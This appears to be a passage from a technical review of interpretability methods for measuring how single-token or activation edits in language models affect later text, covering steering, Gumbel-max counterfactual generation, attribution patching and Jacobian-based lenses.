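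When only a small share of tokens could be steered, both methods changed behavior two to three times as much as steering tokens chosen at random or tokens where the model was uncertain. On tasks that called for fearful or sad text, the method with a memory achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering only about half of them. Steering fewer tokens also kept the text more fluent. In a separate test with a vector that reduces toxicity, perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is, where lower is better) was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. With half of the tokens steered, it was 23.9 when the method with a memory chose them and 30.2 when they were chosen at random.

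These results show that the effect of an edit depends on which token receives it. But comparing steered and unsteered tokens within a response can't measure the effect of an edit at a particular token, because the method steers a token precisely when the text before it is off target. Comparing rollouts that start from the same point, with and without the edit, would avoid this problem.

For their mathematical analysis, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that alignment $s_t$ changes from token to token according to

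$$s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + (1 - \phi)\beta_0 + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the method steers token $t$ and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the effect of steering on the next token, $\phi$ is the share of alignment that carries over, $\beta_0$ is the level without steering and $\eta_t$ is noise. If $\phi$ is 0.8, one edit has only about 13% of its initial effect ten tokens later, while steering every token builds up to five times the initial effect of one edit. Prefix Steering doesn't fit this picture well. When one edit made a model begin its reply to a harmful request with *Sorry*, the rest of the reply was a refusal too. A written word stays in the context, and it can keep an effect going that would otherwise fade.

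The layer at which researchers measure alignment also affects what they can detect. An edit after layer $L$ can change later tokens' states at layer $L$ only by changing the words, not through the cache. Eshraghi and colleagues measure alignment at the layer where they steer, so their methods respond to edits at earlier tokens only if those edits changed the text.

The same restriction helps explain a result that seems to conflict with Prefix Steering. Sun and colleagues added vectors at layers 24 and 28 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model canceled them almost completely by the next token. They measured this at the edited layer, where a new token's state starts without the vector and can't get it from the cache. The edit may still have changed higher layers or later words.

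### Which route carries a brief edit?

Zhu and Zhu suggest that an early edit might put the model into a lasting internal state, or that it might change the first words, which then influence the rest. They say their experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The cache-swap test could separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden states. A researcher would steer the last prompt token, let the model write $n$ tokens and save the cache, then rebuild the cache from the same prompt and tokens without steering. The researcher would then sample many continuations from each cache and compare how often the model refuses. Repeating this for $n = 0, 1, 10$ and $100$ would show when the words alone become enough to carry the effect. At $n = 0$ there are no new words, so the whole effect is in the cache. If *Sorry* is enough to sustain the refusal, the difference between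 the caches should nearly vanish at $n = 1$. If the difference is still large at $n = 100$, the hidden states must be adding something that the words don't.

How an effect is divided between the two routes depends on where the researcher cuts the text. If an altered hidden state causes the model to write *Sorry*, its effect counts toward the hidden-state route before the word appears and toward the text route afterward. Researchers should report the cut point with any estimate.

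The math tasks would be more informative than the refusals, because a long stretch of reasoning separates the edit from the answer's format. The researcher could cut the text just before the final answer and compare the probability of a box under the two caches. To keep the text fixed, the researcher could take reasoning that the model wrote without steering and process it with the last prompt token steered. If the format still changed, the edit would have affected the answer without changing the words of the reasoning.

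## What would the same response have been with one token different?

Rollouts show how an edit changes responses on average, but not how it would have changed one particular response. Suppose a model read *Status: pending*, wrote a reply and canceled the order. Sampling again with *shipped* in place of *pending* can't show whether the edit would have changed this reply, because a second sample might differ even if the prompt stayed the same.

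In causal inference, an intervention question is about the distribution of outcomes after a change. A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened, and its answer must hold everything about that case fixed except the change and its consequences. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) applies this distinction to text. The counterfactual version of a response is what the model would have written after the edit with the same random draws during sampling.

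*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a response that gives the model's favorite color as blue, the color of the sea. If a researcher changes *blue* to *purple* and samples the later tokens with new random draws, the model might continue with *Thanks for asking*. If the researcher reuses the original draws, the model might generate text describing purple as the color of lavender.

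### Separating the model from its random draws

To reuse the draws, the researcher needs a sampler that keeps the randomness apart from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max method does this. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, it draws a noise value $g_v$, adds it to the token's logit $\ell_v$ and picks the token with the largest total:

$$t = \arg\max_v \,(\ell_v + g_v), \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

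Each $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the formula turns it into a draw from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose noise values are 0.2 and 0.4:

| Run | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | Model's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | A | 0.62 |
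| Milder edit | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | A | 0.57 |
| Stronger edit | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | B | 0.48 |

B's noise is 0.2 higher than A's, so the model picks A as long as A's logit is more than 0.2 higher than B's. The milder edit makes A less likely in general but wouldn't have changed this choice. With freshly drawn noise, the model would have picked B 38% of the time even without an edit.

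Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability. An edit can switch the model's choice to another token only if it multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model picks A when A has probability 0.6 and the alternative has 0.4. If an edit changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the model must still pick A.

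### After the first different word

Once one token differs, the model computes every later distribution from different text. The sampler adds the noise it used for the original response to the new logits, which may change another token and, in turn, the distributions after it.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses everything she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When the model reused the original draws, only the name changed for more than a sentence. Then the plot changed too, and Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Deleting *trusty* from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words.

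Since the noise was the same, the new name must have changed the ending. But *Maeve* may not generally lead to happier stories. Two words may have been nearly tied at some point, and the new name may have changed which one was chosen. Only an average over many stories could show a general tendency.

The replay also assigns noise to tokens by position. If an extra token shifts the rest of the new text by one position, the sampler chooses each later token using the noise originally used for the token after it, and much of the similarity will probably disappear.

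In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues made two altered versions of each of 2,000 responses, replacing one token in each version. For both models they tested, the text after the replacement was closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise. They measured closeness by the number of single edits needed to turn one text into the other.

They also used the method to look for bias. Llama 3 8B generated fictional census records that listed each person's sex before other details, such as occupation, and then income. To measure the total effect of sex on income, they changed the sex and had the model regenerate everything after it with the same noise. To measure the direct effect, they kept the details in between unchanged. Under both measures, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same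 or risen had they been men. Comparing median incomes in the original records would have missed this pattern, because the median was the same for both sexes. The total effect varied more than the direct effect.

### Text whose noise nobody recorded

Chatzi and colleagues could replay the noise because they had saved the state of the random number generator at every step. For text without such a record, Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that could have produced it:

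1. Run the original model over the text to get the logits $\ell_v$ at each position.
2. Draw a total for the observed word from a Gumbel distribution centered (in the sense of its location parameter) on $\log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$.
3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution with location $\ell_v$, restricted to values below the observed word's total.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.
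5. Generate text after the edit with this noise, and draw new noise for any positions beyond the end of the original.

In the two-token example, suppose we know only that the model chose A. If step 2 gives A a total of 1.2, A's noise is 0.2, and B's could be anything below 0.7. B then wins under the stronger edit only if its noise is above 0.1. Across all the noise that could have led the model to choose A, the choice switches to B about 24% of the time. Inferred noise therefore gives a range of counterfactual texts, so the researcher has to sample several, whereas recorded noise gives only one.

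Inferred noise is harder to interpret if the model didn't write the text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used inferred noise to rewrite student essays so that they would earn a different score but still resemble the originals. Many student phrases are unlikely under the model, and an unlikely word can be sampled only with unusually favorable noise. The researchers describe such noise as closer to a residual, the part of the text that the model doesn't explain, than to a meaningful signal.

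Reusing the noise can also suppress the effect of the edit. When McNichols and colleagues trained a model to imitate student writing and then reused the noise, the rewritten summaries' similarity to the originals rose to 0.80 out of 1 in one dataset, but the agreement between their intended scores and the scores they received fell to about zero. The rewrites followed the intended score only after further training on pairs of better and worse matches to a target score.

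### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to test whether common ways of changing a model affect unrelated text. They changed the model rather than a single token, but the replay works the same way. They took the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue 500 of them by up to 25 tokens, and replayed the noise in the changed model. If the model is unchanged, the replay reproduces the text exactly, so any difference is an effect of the change.

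The most precise method was MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by adjusting the weights of some MLPs. One edit placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another placed koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Even these edits changed unrelated text by a normalized edit distance of 10% to 15%. Steering toward honesty or a different gender, and training a model to follow instructions, had larger effects. After instruction training, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about an Egyptian squash player.

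These distances combine the direct effects of a change with the effects that pass through earlier words, because one early change can alter everything after it. To measure only the direct effects, a researcher could keep the original text and count the positions at which the changed model, with the same noise, would have picked a different next word. Regenerating the text would include both kinds of effect.

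The same problem affects sentences about the edited fact. In one original sentence, the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, but in the counterfactual it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The founder may have changed as a side effect of the edit, or because the new name is more plausible after *Rome*. Of 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 45.4% still did so after the edit. That share probably overstates how often the edited model would write *Paris* in new text, because noise inferred from a sentence with *Paris* favors *Paris*.

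### Fewer rollouts for the same average

Shared noise is also useful to researchers who want only the average effect. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, had different models answer the same questions with the same noise. Let $R$ and $R'$ be the scores of the two responses, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

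$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}(R, R')$$

where the covariance is the one under shared noise. The average difference is the same either way, because each response on its own still has its usual distribution. But if the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the difference varies less, so the researcher needs fewer samples.

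If shared noise gave the scores a correlation of 0.75, a standard error of 1 percentage point would require 1,250 rollouts per arm instead of the 5,000 in the earlier example.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured reductions of this size. Comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same error, and comparing more similar models took up to 75% fewer. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and the comparison took no fewer samples. A token edit leaves the model the same, which should help, but the benefit probably shrinks over a long rollout as the two texts diverge.

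Sharing noise changes the results when a judge compares responses in pairs. Suppose only two answers are possible, and an edit raises the probability of the better one from 0.4 to 0.5. With separate noise, the edited run wins 30% of pairs and loses 20%. With shared Gumbel noise, it wins 10% and loses none. The net advantage is 10 percentage points in both cases, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that rankings of three or more models can change. In their experiment, Llama 3.1 8B tied for first with a compressed version of itself under separate noise, but ranked first alone under shared noise.

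### Why the outputs don't settle the answer

The share of responses that an edit would have improved depends on how the sampling noise pairs the original run with the edited one, which the model's probabilities don't determine. Suppose a model denies half of all requests when the status is *pending* and half when it is *shipped*. Depending on the sampler, changing the status might leave every decision the same or reverse every one. Both samplers produce 50% denials under each status, so we can't distinguish them with any number of ordinary rollouts. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a general version of this example, in which the same outputs fit counterfactual probabilities of both 0 and 1.

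Under Gumbel-max sampling, the stronger edit in the two-token example would have changed 24% of the responses that gave A. With other samplers that have the same token probabilities, this figure could be anywhere from 24% to 84%.

Inverse transform sampling is a common alternative. It lists the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a segment of the line from 0 to 1 with length equal to its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the random number is 0.25, so the sampler picks B. An edit then changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. B is now twice as likely, but the same random number gives A, because A's segment now includes 0.25. If B came first in the list, any random number that gave B before the edit would still give B after it. The counterfactual token therefore depends on the arbitrary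 order of the vocabulary.

Counterfactual stability rules out such switches. Chatzi and colleagues found that inverse transform sampling preserved less of the original text than Gumbel-max did, but more than fresh draws did. When only two tokens are possible, stability determines the answer, so every stable sampler gives 24% in the example, but stable samplers can disagree when there are three or more.

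Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an assumption from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If the scores are the logits and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the language model's probabilities. This makes the answer unique only if one accepts Thurstone's model, and they acknowledge that they justify it largely by precedent.

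Beckers objects that Gumbel-max imposes more than stability. In one example, three words have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model picks the second. An edit changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The second word is no longer possible, and stability rules out neither of the others. Yet Gumbel-max gives them counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 0.40 and 0.60. Beckers argues that nothing in the observed choice justifies this shift.

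Beckers proposes treating the sampling as truly random. The original response then gives no information about what the model would have written after a different prompt, so a fresh rollout is a valid counterfactual. This works for any model, including one whose sampler is secret. Researchers who want the new text to stay close to the original can add that as an explicit restriction. Beckers warns against adding it when searching for small edits that lead to very different outputs, because it makes such edits harder to find.

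Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and an edit to the prompt leaves the probabilities the same. Beckers' view has the awkward consequence that the model would probably have picked a different number after the edit, whereas under Gumbel-max it would have picked the same one. The Gumbel-max answer seems more useful for judging whether an edit changed a given response. But it is a convention, so researchers should report the noise model with the result and, where they can, check the result against another stable sampler.

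A real program does use one particular sampler, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, is a form of Gumbel-max. So there is a fact about what that program would have done with the same random state and one token different, but it depends on the sampler as well as the model. Switching samplers can change the result without changing any of the model's probabilities.

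Researchers can also report a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the Gumbel-max answer for step-by-step decision problems whose probabilities are uncertain. A language model's token probabilities are known, so the range would instead have to cover different noise models.

### Keeping the words or keeping the meaning

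*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends noise replay to AI agents. It covers how an agent's actions, its environment's response and its final report would have changed if the user had given a different instruction. But an action with the same wording can mean something different in a new situation.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 means facing the animal. Noise inferred from the first choice favors the token *2*, so the replay makes the agent more likely to face the lion, even though its first choice was cautious. The same bias appears in the two-token example. After the stronger edit, A has a probability of 0.48 in a fresh draw but 0.76 in a replay, because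 the model chose A the first time.

Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the response:

1. Label the original response with a category, such as *cautious*, and infer noise that fits this category rather than the exact words.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each category is in the new situation.
3. Sample responses from the model in the new situation, and weight them to match those probabilities.

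They tested this on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, after steering the model from male to female subjects. With token-level replay, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases. When they used the profession as the category, the share fell to 4%. When they changed one word of the prompt for Reddit comments, the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with token-level replay and 2% with their method.

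These figures show that the method preserves the chosen category, as designed, but not that it gives a truer account of what the model would have written. If steering a biography toward a woman makes *nurse* more likely and *surgeon* less likely, a method that holds the profession steady may hide the effect a researcher wants to find. How often the category is preserved also depends on which categories are used. The category of Llama-3.2-1B's comments changed in 41% of cases when another language model found the categories automatically, compared with 5% when the category was emotion.

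## Can the effect on later tokens be estimated without rerunning the model?

A researcher can measure the effect of one edit by making it and running the model again. The number of runs becomes a problem when the researcher doesn't know where to look. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

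In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating all of these patches together from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the outcome would change with each activation. It takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, so for the heads of GPT-2 XL the method needs about 30,000 times less compute than running each patch separately.

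### One gradient for every patch

Let $F(h)$ be the outcome, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation $h$, with everything after $h$ free to respond. A patch changes $h$ by $\delta$. A Taylor expansion gives the effect:

$$F(h + \delta) - F(h) = \delta \cdot \nabla F(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta + \dots$$

Here $\nabla F$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The two ordinary runs give $\delta$ for every activation, and the backward pass gives every gradient, so each estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum.

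Dropping the other terms causes little error if the patch is small or $F$ is nearly linear. If $F(h) = h^2$ and $h = 1$, a patch of 0.1 changes the outcome by 0.21, and the estimate is 0.20. A patch of 2 changes it by 8, but the estimate is 4.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of the model, such as one head's output, but bad for the whole residual stream at a position. Replacing a word changes that whole stream at once, so the approximation is likely to be poor for token edits. It also saves little computation when testing one replacement, since an exact measurement takes only one more run. The method is more useful for searching over many patches, because a researcher can estimate them all and then measure the most promising ones exactly.

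The estimates add up within a layer, so the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates at each position. Adding estimates from different layers can count the same route twice, as in the linear two-token example.

### Later tokens in the Jacobian

The gradient of a single outcome doesn't show which later tokens carried the effect. For that, we need the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of many outputs with respect to many inputs. Take the hidden states of three tokens at one layer as the inputs and their states at a higher layer as the outputs. Let $J_{ts}$ be the derivative of token $t$'s higher state with respect to token $s$'s lower state. Each $J_{ts}$ is itself a matrix, or block:

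$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ J_{21} & J_{22} & 0 \\ J_{31} & J_{32} & J_{33} \end{pmatrix}$$

The blocks above the diagonal are zero because no token can affect an earlier one. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) proves this for causal attention. The diagonal blocks describe each token's effect on its own state at higher layers, and the blocks below the diagonal describe its effect on later tokens.

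Some common summaries of such a matrix don't depend on the lower blocks. Its eigenvalues, for example, depend only on the diagonal blocks, as *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) points out. With one number per token, both eigenvalues of the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ are 1 whether $c$ is 0 or 100, although $c$ is the whole effect of the first token on the second.

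If we ignore normalization and hold the attention weights fixed, the Jacobian block from token $s$ to token $t$ for one attention head is $\alpha_{ts} W$, where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight and $W$ is the matrix that turns a state into the head's output. This may be why attention is a reasonable rough guide to influence. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a reliable correlation, across models, between the attention a token receives and its share of influence in the Jacobian from inputs to outputs.

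### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose a researcher edits token 1, and the model makes its prediction at token 3. Let $A_{ts}$ be the blocks for the first layer and $B_{ts}$ the blocks for the second. By the chain rule, the effect of token 1's initial state on token 3's final state is

$$\frac{\partial h_3^{(2)}}{\partial h_1^{(0)}} = B_{33}A_{31} + B_{31}A_{11} + B_{32}A_{21}$$

In the first term, the influence moves to token 3 in the first layer and stays there. In the second, it stays at token 1 for a layer and then moves to token 3. In the third, it goes through token 2. Freezing token 2's states removes only the third term.

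Let each state be a single number again, with $A_{11} = B_{33} = 1$, $A_{31} = B_{31} = 0.1$, $A_{21} = 0.8$ and $B_{32} = 1$. The full derivative is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.0$, and the derivative with token 2 frozen is 0.2. These equal the total and direct effects in the linear two-token example.

An ordinary backward pass gives the full derivative, so attribution patching approximates the total effect that a researcher would measure by recomputing the later states. To estimate the direct effect, the researcher treats token 2's states as constants in the backward pass. Both points also apply to deeper models. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) writes the Jacobian as a sum over all the directed paths between two positions, and an ordinary backward pass computes this sum without listing the paths.

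Freezing the context introduces no error if the edited token is the last one. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, held all other tokens' states fixed and used a linear model of only 32 dimensions to approximate how the last token's state changes from layer to layer. With this model, they predicted how strongly a small change at each layer would affect the final state. Across ten text classification tasks, the predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large.

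This accuracy doesn't carry over to edits earlier in the prompt. Nettasinghe and Joseph needed only the diagonal blocks because they edited the last token, and the tokens before it couldn't respond. If a researcher edited a token in the middle and froze everything else, the same linear model would leave out every effect on later tokens.

### Saturated attention and canceling effects

Kramár and colleagues studied two ways in which attribution patching can give an important component a score near zero. Such misses are worse than false alarms because researchers normally check only the components with high scores.

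One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturated attention. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first token's attention weight is 0.998, so close to 1 that its derivative with respect to the score is only 0.0025. If an edit lowers that score by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the drop is only 0.02.

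Their improved method, AtP\*, therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\text{estimate} = (\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha}$$

Doing this for every query and key costs less than two ordinary runs.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$. Self-repair could easily produce such cases, because later layers offset most of a component's contribution.

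To catch these misses, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output at all positions. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one layer carries most of the indirect effect, blocking it leaves mostly the direct effect. Two of the worst misses that this step corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The score is useful for finding components to test, but it no longer estimates the total effect because it averages the sizes of several partial effects.

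### Newer corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang argue that fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they correct only the local part of the error. This criticism applies better to AtP\*'s attention fix than to its repeated backward passes, which affect routes through every layer.

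Their own correction adds the second term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. One more backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, so the program never has to build the enormous matrix $H$. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

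| Model and task | Attribution patching | With the second term | In five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, *Mary and John* | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *Mary and John* | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, *Mary and John* | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot. The factual task is the most relevant to token edits, because Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts by replacing one token with a random one. Even with five steps, the error was still about half of the range. A random token is an extreme replacement, so a more similar one might give better results.

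Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the old and new activations, was about as accurate as the five-step correction in most of the smaller models. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

The second term can also help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate and flag the components with a high ratio. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. One flagged component was head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name in the *Mary and John* task. It ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

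Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to correct the estimates. They patch a small representative sample of neurons, find the median error and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount, because the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a given prompt. They use their remaining patches to measure the neurons with the largest estimates.

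With 256 measurements per layer, this shift lowered the error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same running time. In Qwen3-32B, it lowered the error by 14% to 18% with about 1% of the neurons measured. The median has to come from a representative sample of neurons. A shift based on the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

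Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the *Mary and John* task in Qwen2.5-7B. All of these tests scored neurons or attention heads, so they don't show how well the corrections would rank token positions.

### The Jacobian lens

Attribution patching needs a particular edit and a particular outcome. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asks more generally which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they average the blocks of the Jacobian between that layer and the final one:

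$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

The average covers source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ at or after the source, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. To read a hidden state $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

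where $W_U$ converts a final state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and so treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last.

A 128-token sequence has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. Gurnee and colleagues weight the pairs equally, so over 98% of the blocks in the average describe effects on later tokens. The average discards the distance between positions, so it doesn't show whether a word would become more likely at the next token or fifty tokens later.

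To test the lens, Gurnee and colleagues edited hidden states along its directions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, *Soccer* ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the *Soccer* direction for the *Rugby* direction at every position, the model answered *Rugby*. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five predictions 88% of the time.

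They also split each concept's representation, taken as the model's average state when asked about that concept, into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

In another test, with a longer delay, they added the *lightning* direction to the tokens of a user's message and told the model that someone might have implanted a thought. The model wrote *lightning* where it had to name the thought, but not earlier in its reply. A lens direction can therefore affect a much later token without changing the ones in between.

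These interventions show that the directions matter, but they don't show that $J_\ell$ predicts the size of a single token's effect, because the researchers edited many positions at once and $J_\ell$ is an average over unrelated texts. The results were broadly similar when the lens used only a token's effect on itself, only its effects on later tokens, or frozen attention patterns.

### How far ahead the average reaches

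In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked at the separate blocks before averaging. They measured the strength of the connection between each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B by the squared size of its block. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these strong pairs lay on or near the diagonal, where a token affects its own prediction or those just after it. The rest involved a few positions that influenced many later tokens or were influenced by many earlier ones. The lens is therefore mostly an average of short-range effects and a few long-range ones, even though nearly all of the pairs in it link different tokens.

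Yan and colleagues then built lenses from selected pairs. They tested them on questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which that concept appeared among the lens's top ten words. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20%, and 16.5 with the strongest 1%. Dropping weak pairs seems to remove mostly noise, until too few pairs remain.

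The count was 17.1 when Yan and colleagues kept only each token's effect on itself, and 15.0 when they kept only the effects on other tokens. Either set of effects is enough for most of what can be found with the lens, so the two apparently contain much of the same information. The researchers tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished.

They also explain when an average of tiny changes can describe large ones. If the hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from the hidden states to the average of the current and later final states. Real hidden states aren't exactly normally distributed, and even the best linear fit misses any curvature. Both errors were larger in earlier layers, which may be why the lens often gives unreadable results there.

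A short average horizon doesn't rule out important long-range effects. Most tokens in ordinary text may affect only their neighbors, while a status field affects a decision many sentences later. Gurnee and colleagues also used 128-token sequences, so they couldn't have measured any effect that spans more than 127 tokens.

### Adding up the effect over a sequence

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, keep the later positions separate and use the Jacobian of the text at hand. They choose a set of words that express a concept and estimate how much an activation edit $v$ would raise the total probability of those words over the next $T$ positions:

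$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r^\top \Delta p_t \;\approx\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} r^\top F_t\, J^t v$$

Here $r$ has a 1 for each word in the set and a 0 for every other word, and $\Delta p_t$ is the change in the model's probabilities at position $t$. $J^t$ is the derivative of the logits at position $t$ with respect to the edited activation, and $F_t$ converts changes in logits into changes in probability. For most of the 50 concepts they studied, the effect leveled off within about nine positions, so they stopped there.

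An edit can work better at an earlier token than at the one where the model makes its prediction. Shafran and Geva used the prompt *Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is* and estimated the effect of adding a direction for *green* at each token. The final prediction was most sensitive to changes at the last token, but the added direction mostly affected words other than *green* there. Adding it at the word *green*, seven positions before the end, had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as adding it at the last token.

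The direction that best promotes a concept also depends on the text. The best direction from one text, when applied in another, kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the best direction there, and less than 10% in early layers. This is a reason to estimate what one token does in a prompt with the Jacobian for that prompt, even though it takes more computation, rather than with an average over texts such as the Jacobian lens.

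### The next word has no useful derivative

All of these methods rely on small changes in a state having small effects on what follows, but a model's choice of word doesn't work that way. If *cancel* leads *deny* by 2 logits and the model always picks the most likely word, an edit that narrows the lead to 1 leaves the text unchanged, while one that reverses the lead changes the word and perhaps everything after it. So the derivative of the choice is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it doesn't exist.

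A backward pass therefore holds the text fixed. It accounts for how the edit changes the hidden states of later tokens, but not for how it might change which tokens the model writes. Attribution patching, its corrections and the sequence sum of Shafran and Geva all approximate the edit's effect when later states are recomputed but the text stays the same. The Jacobian lens averages derivatives that are also computed with the text fixed.

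Gurnee and colleagues ran into this limit with concepts that take more than one token to write. They could compute a gradient for *blackmail* only after the model had written *black*, so the lens shows only that fragment. They built a separate set of directions for whole words by averaging the model's states in passages that stopped just before each word.

In the invented order example, even a perfect correction for curvature would bring a gradient estimate only to the fixed-text effect of 28 points, not to the total effect of 87. To see what is missing, let $\lambda$ move the hidden states gradually from *pending* at 0 to *shipped* at 1. Let $P_\lambda(z)$ be the chance that the model writes sentence $z$, and $Q_\lambda(z)$ the chance of a denial after it. By the product rule,

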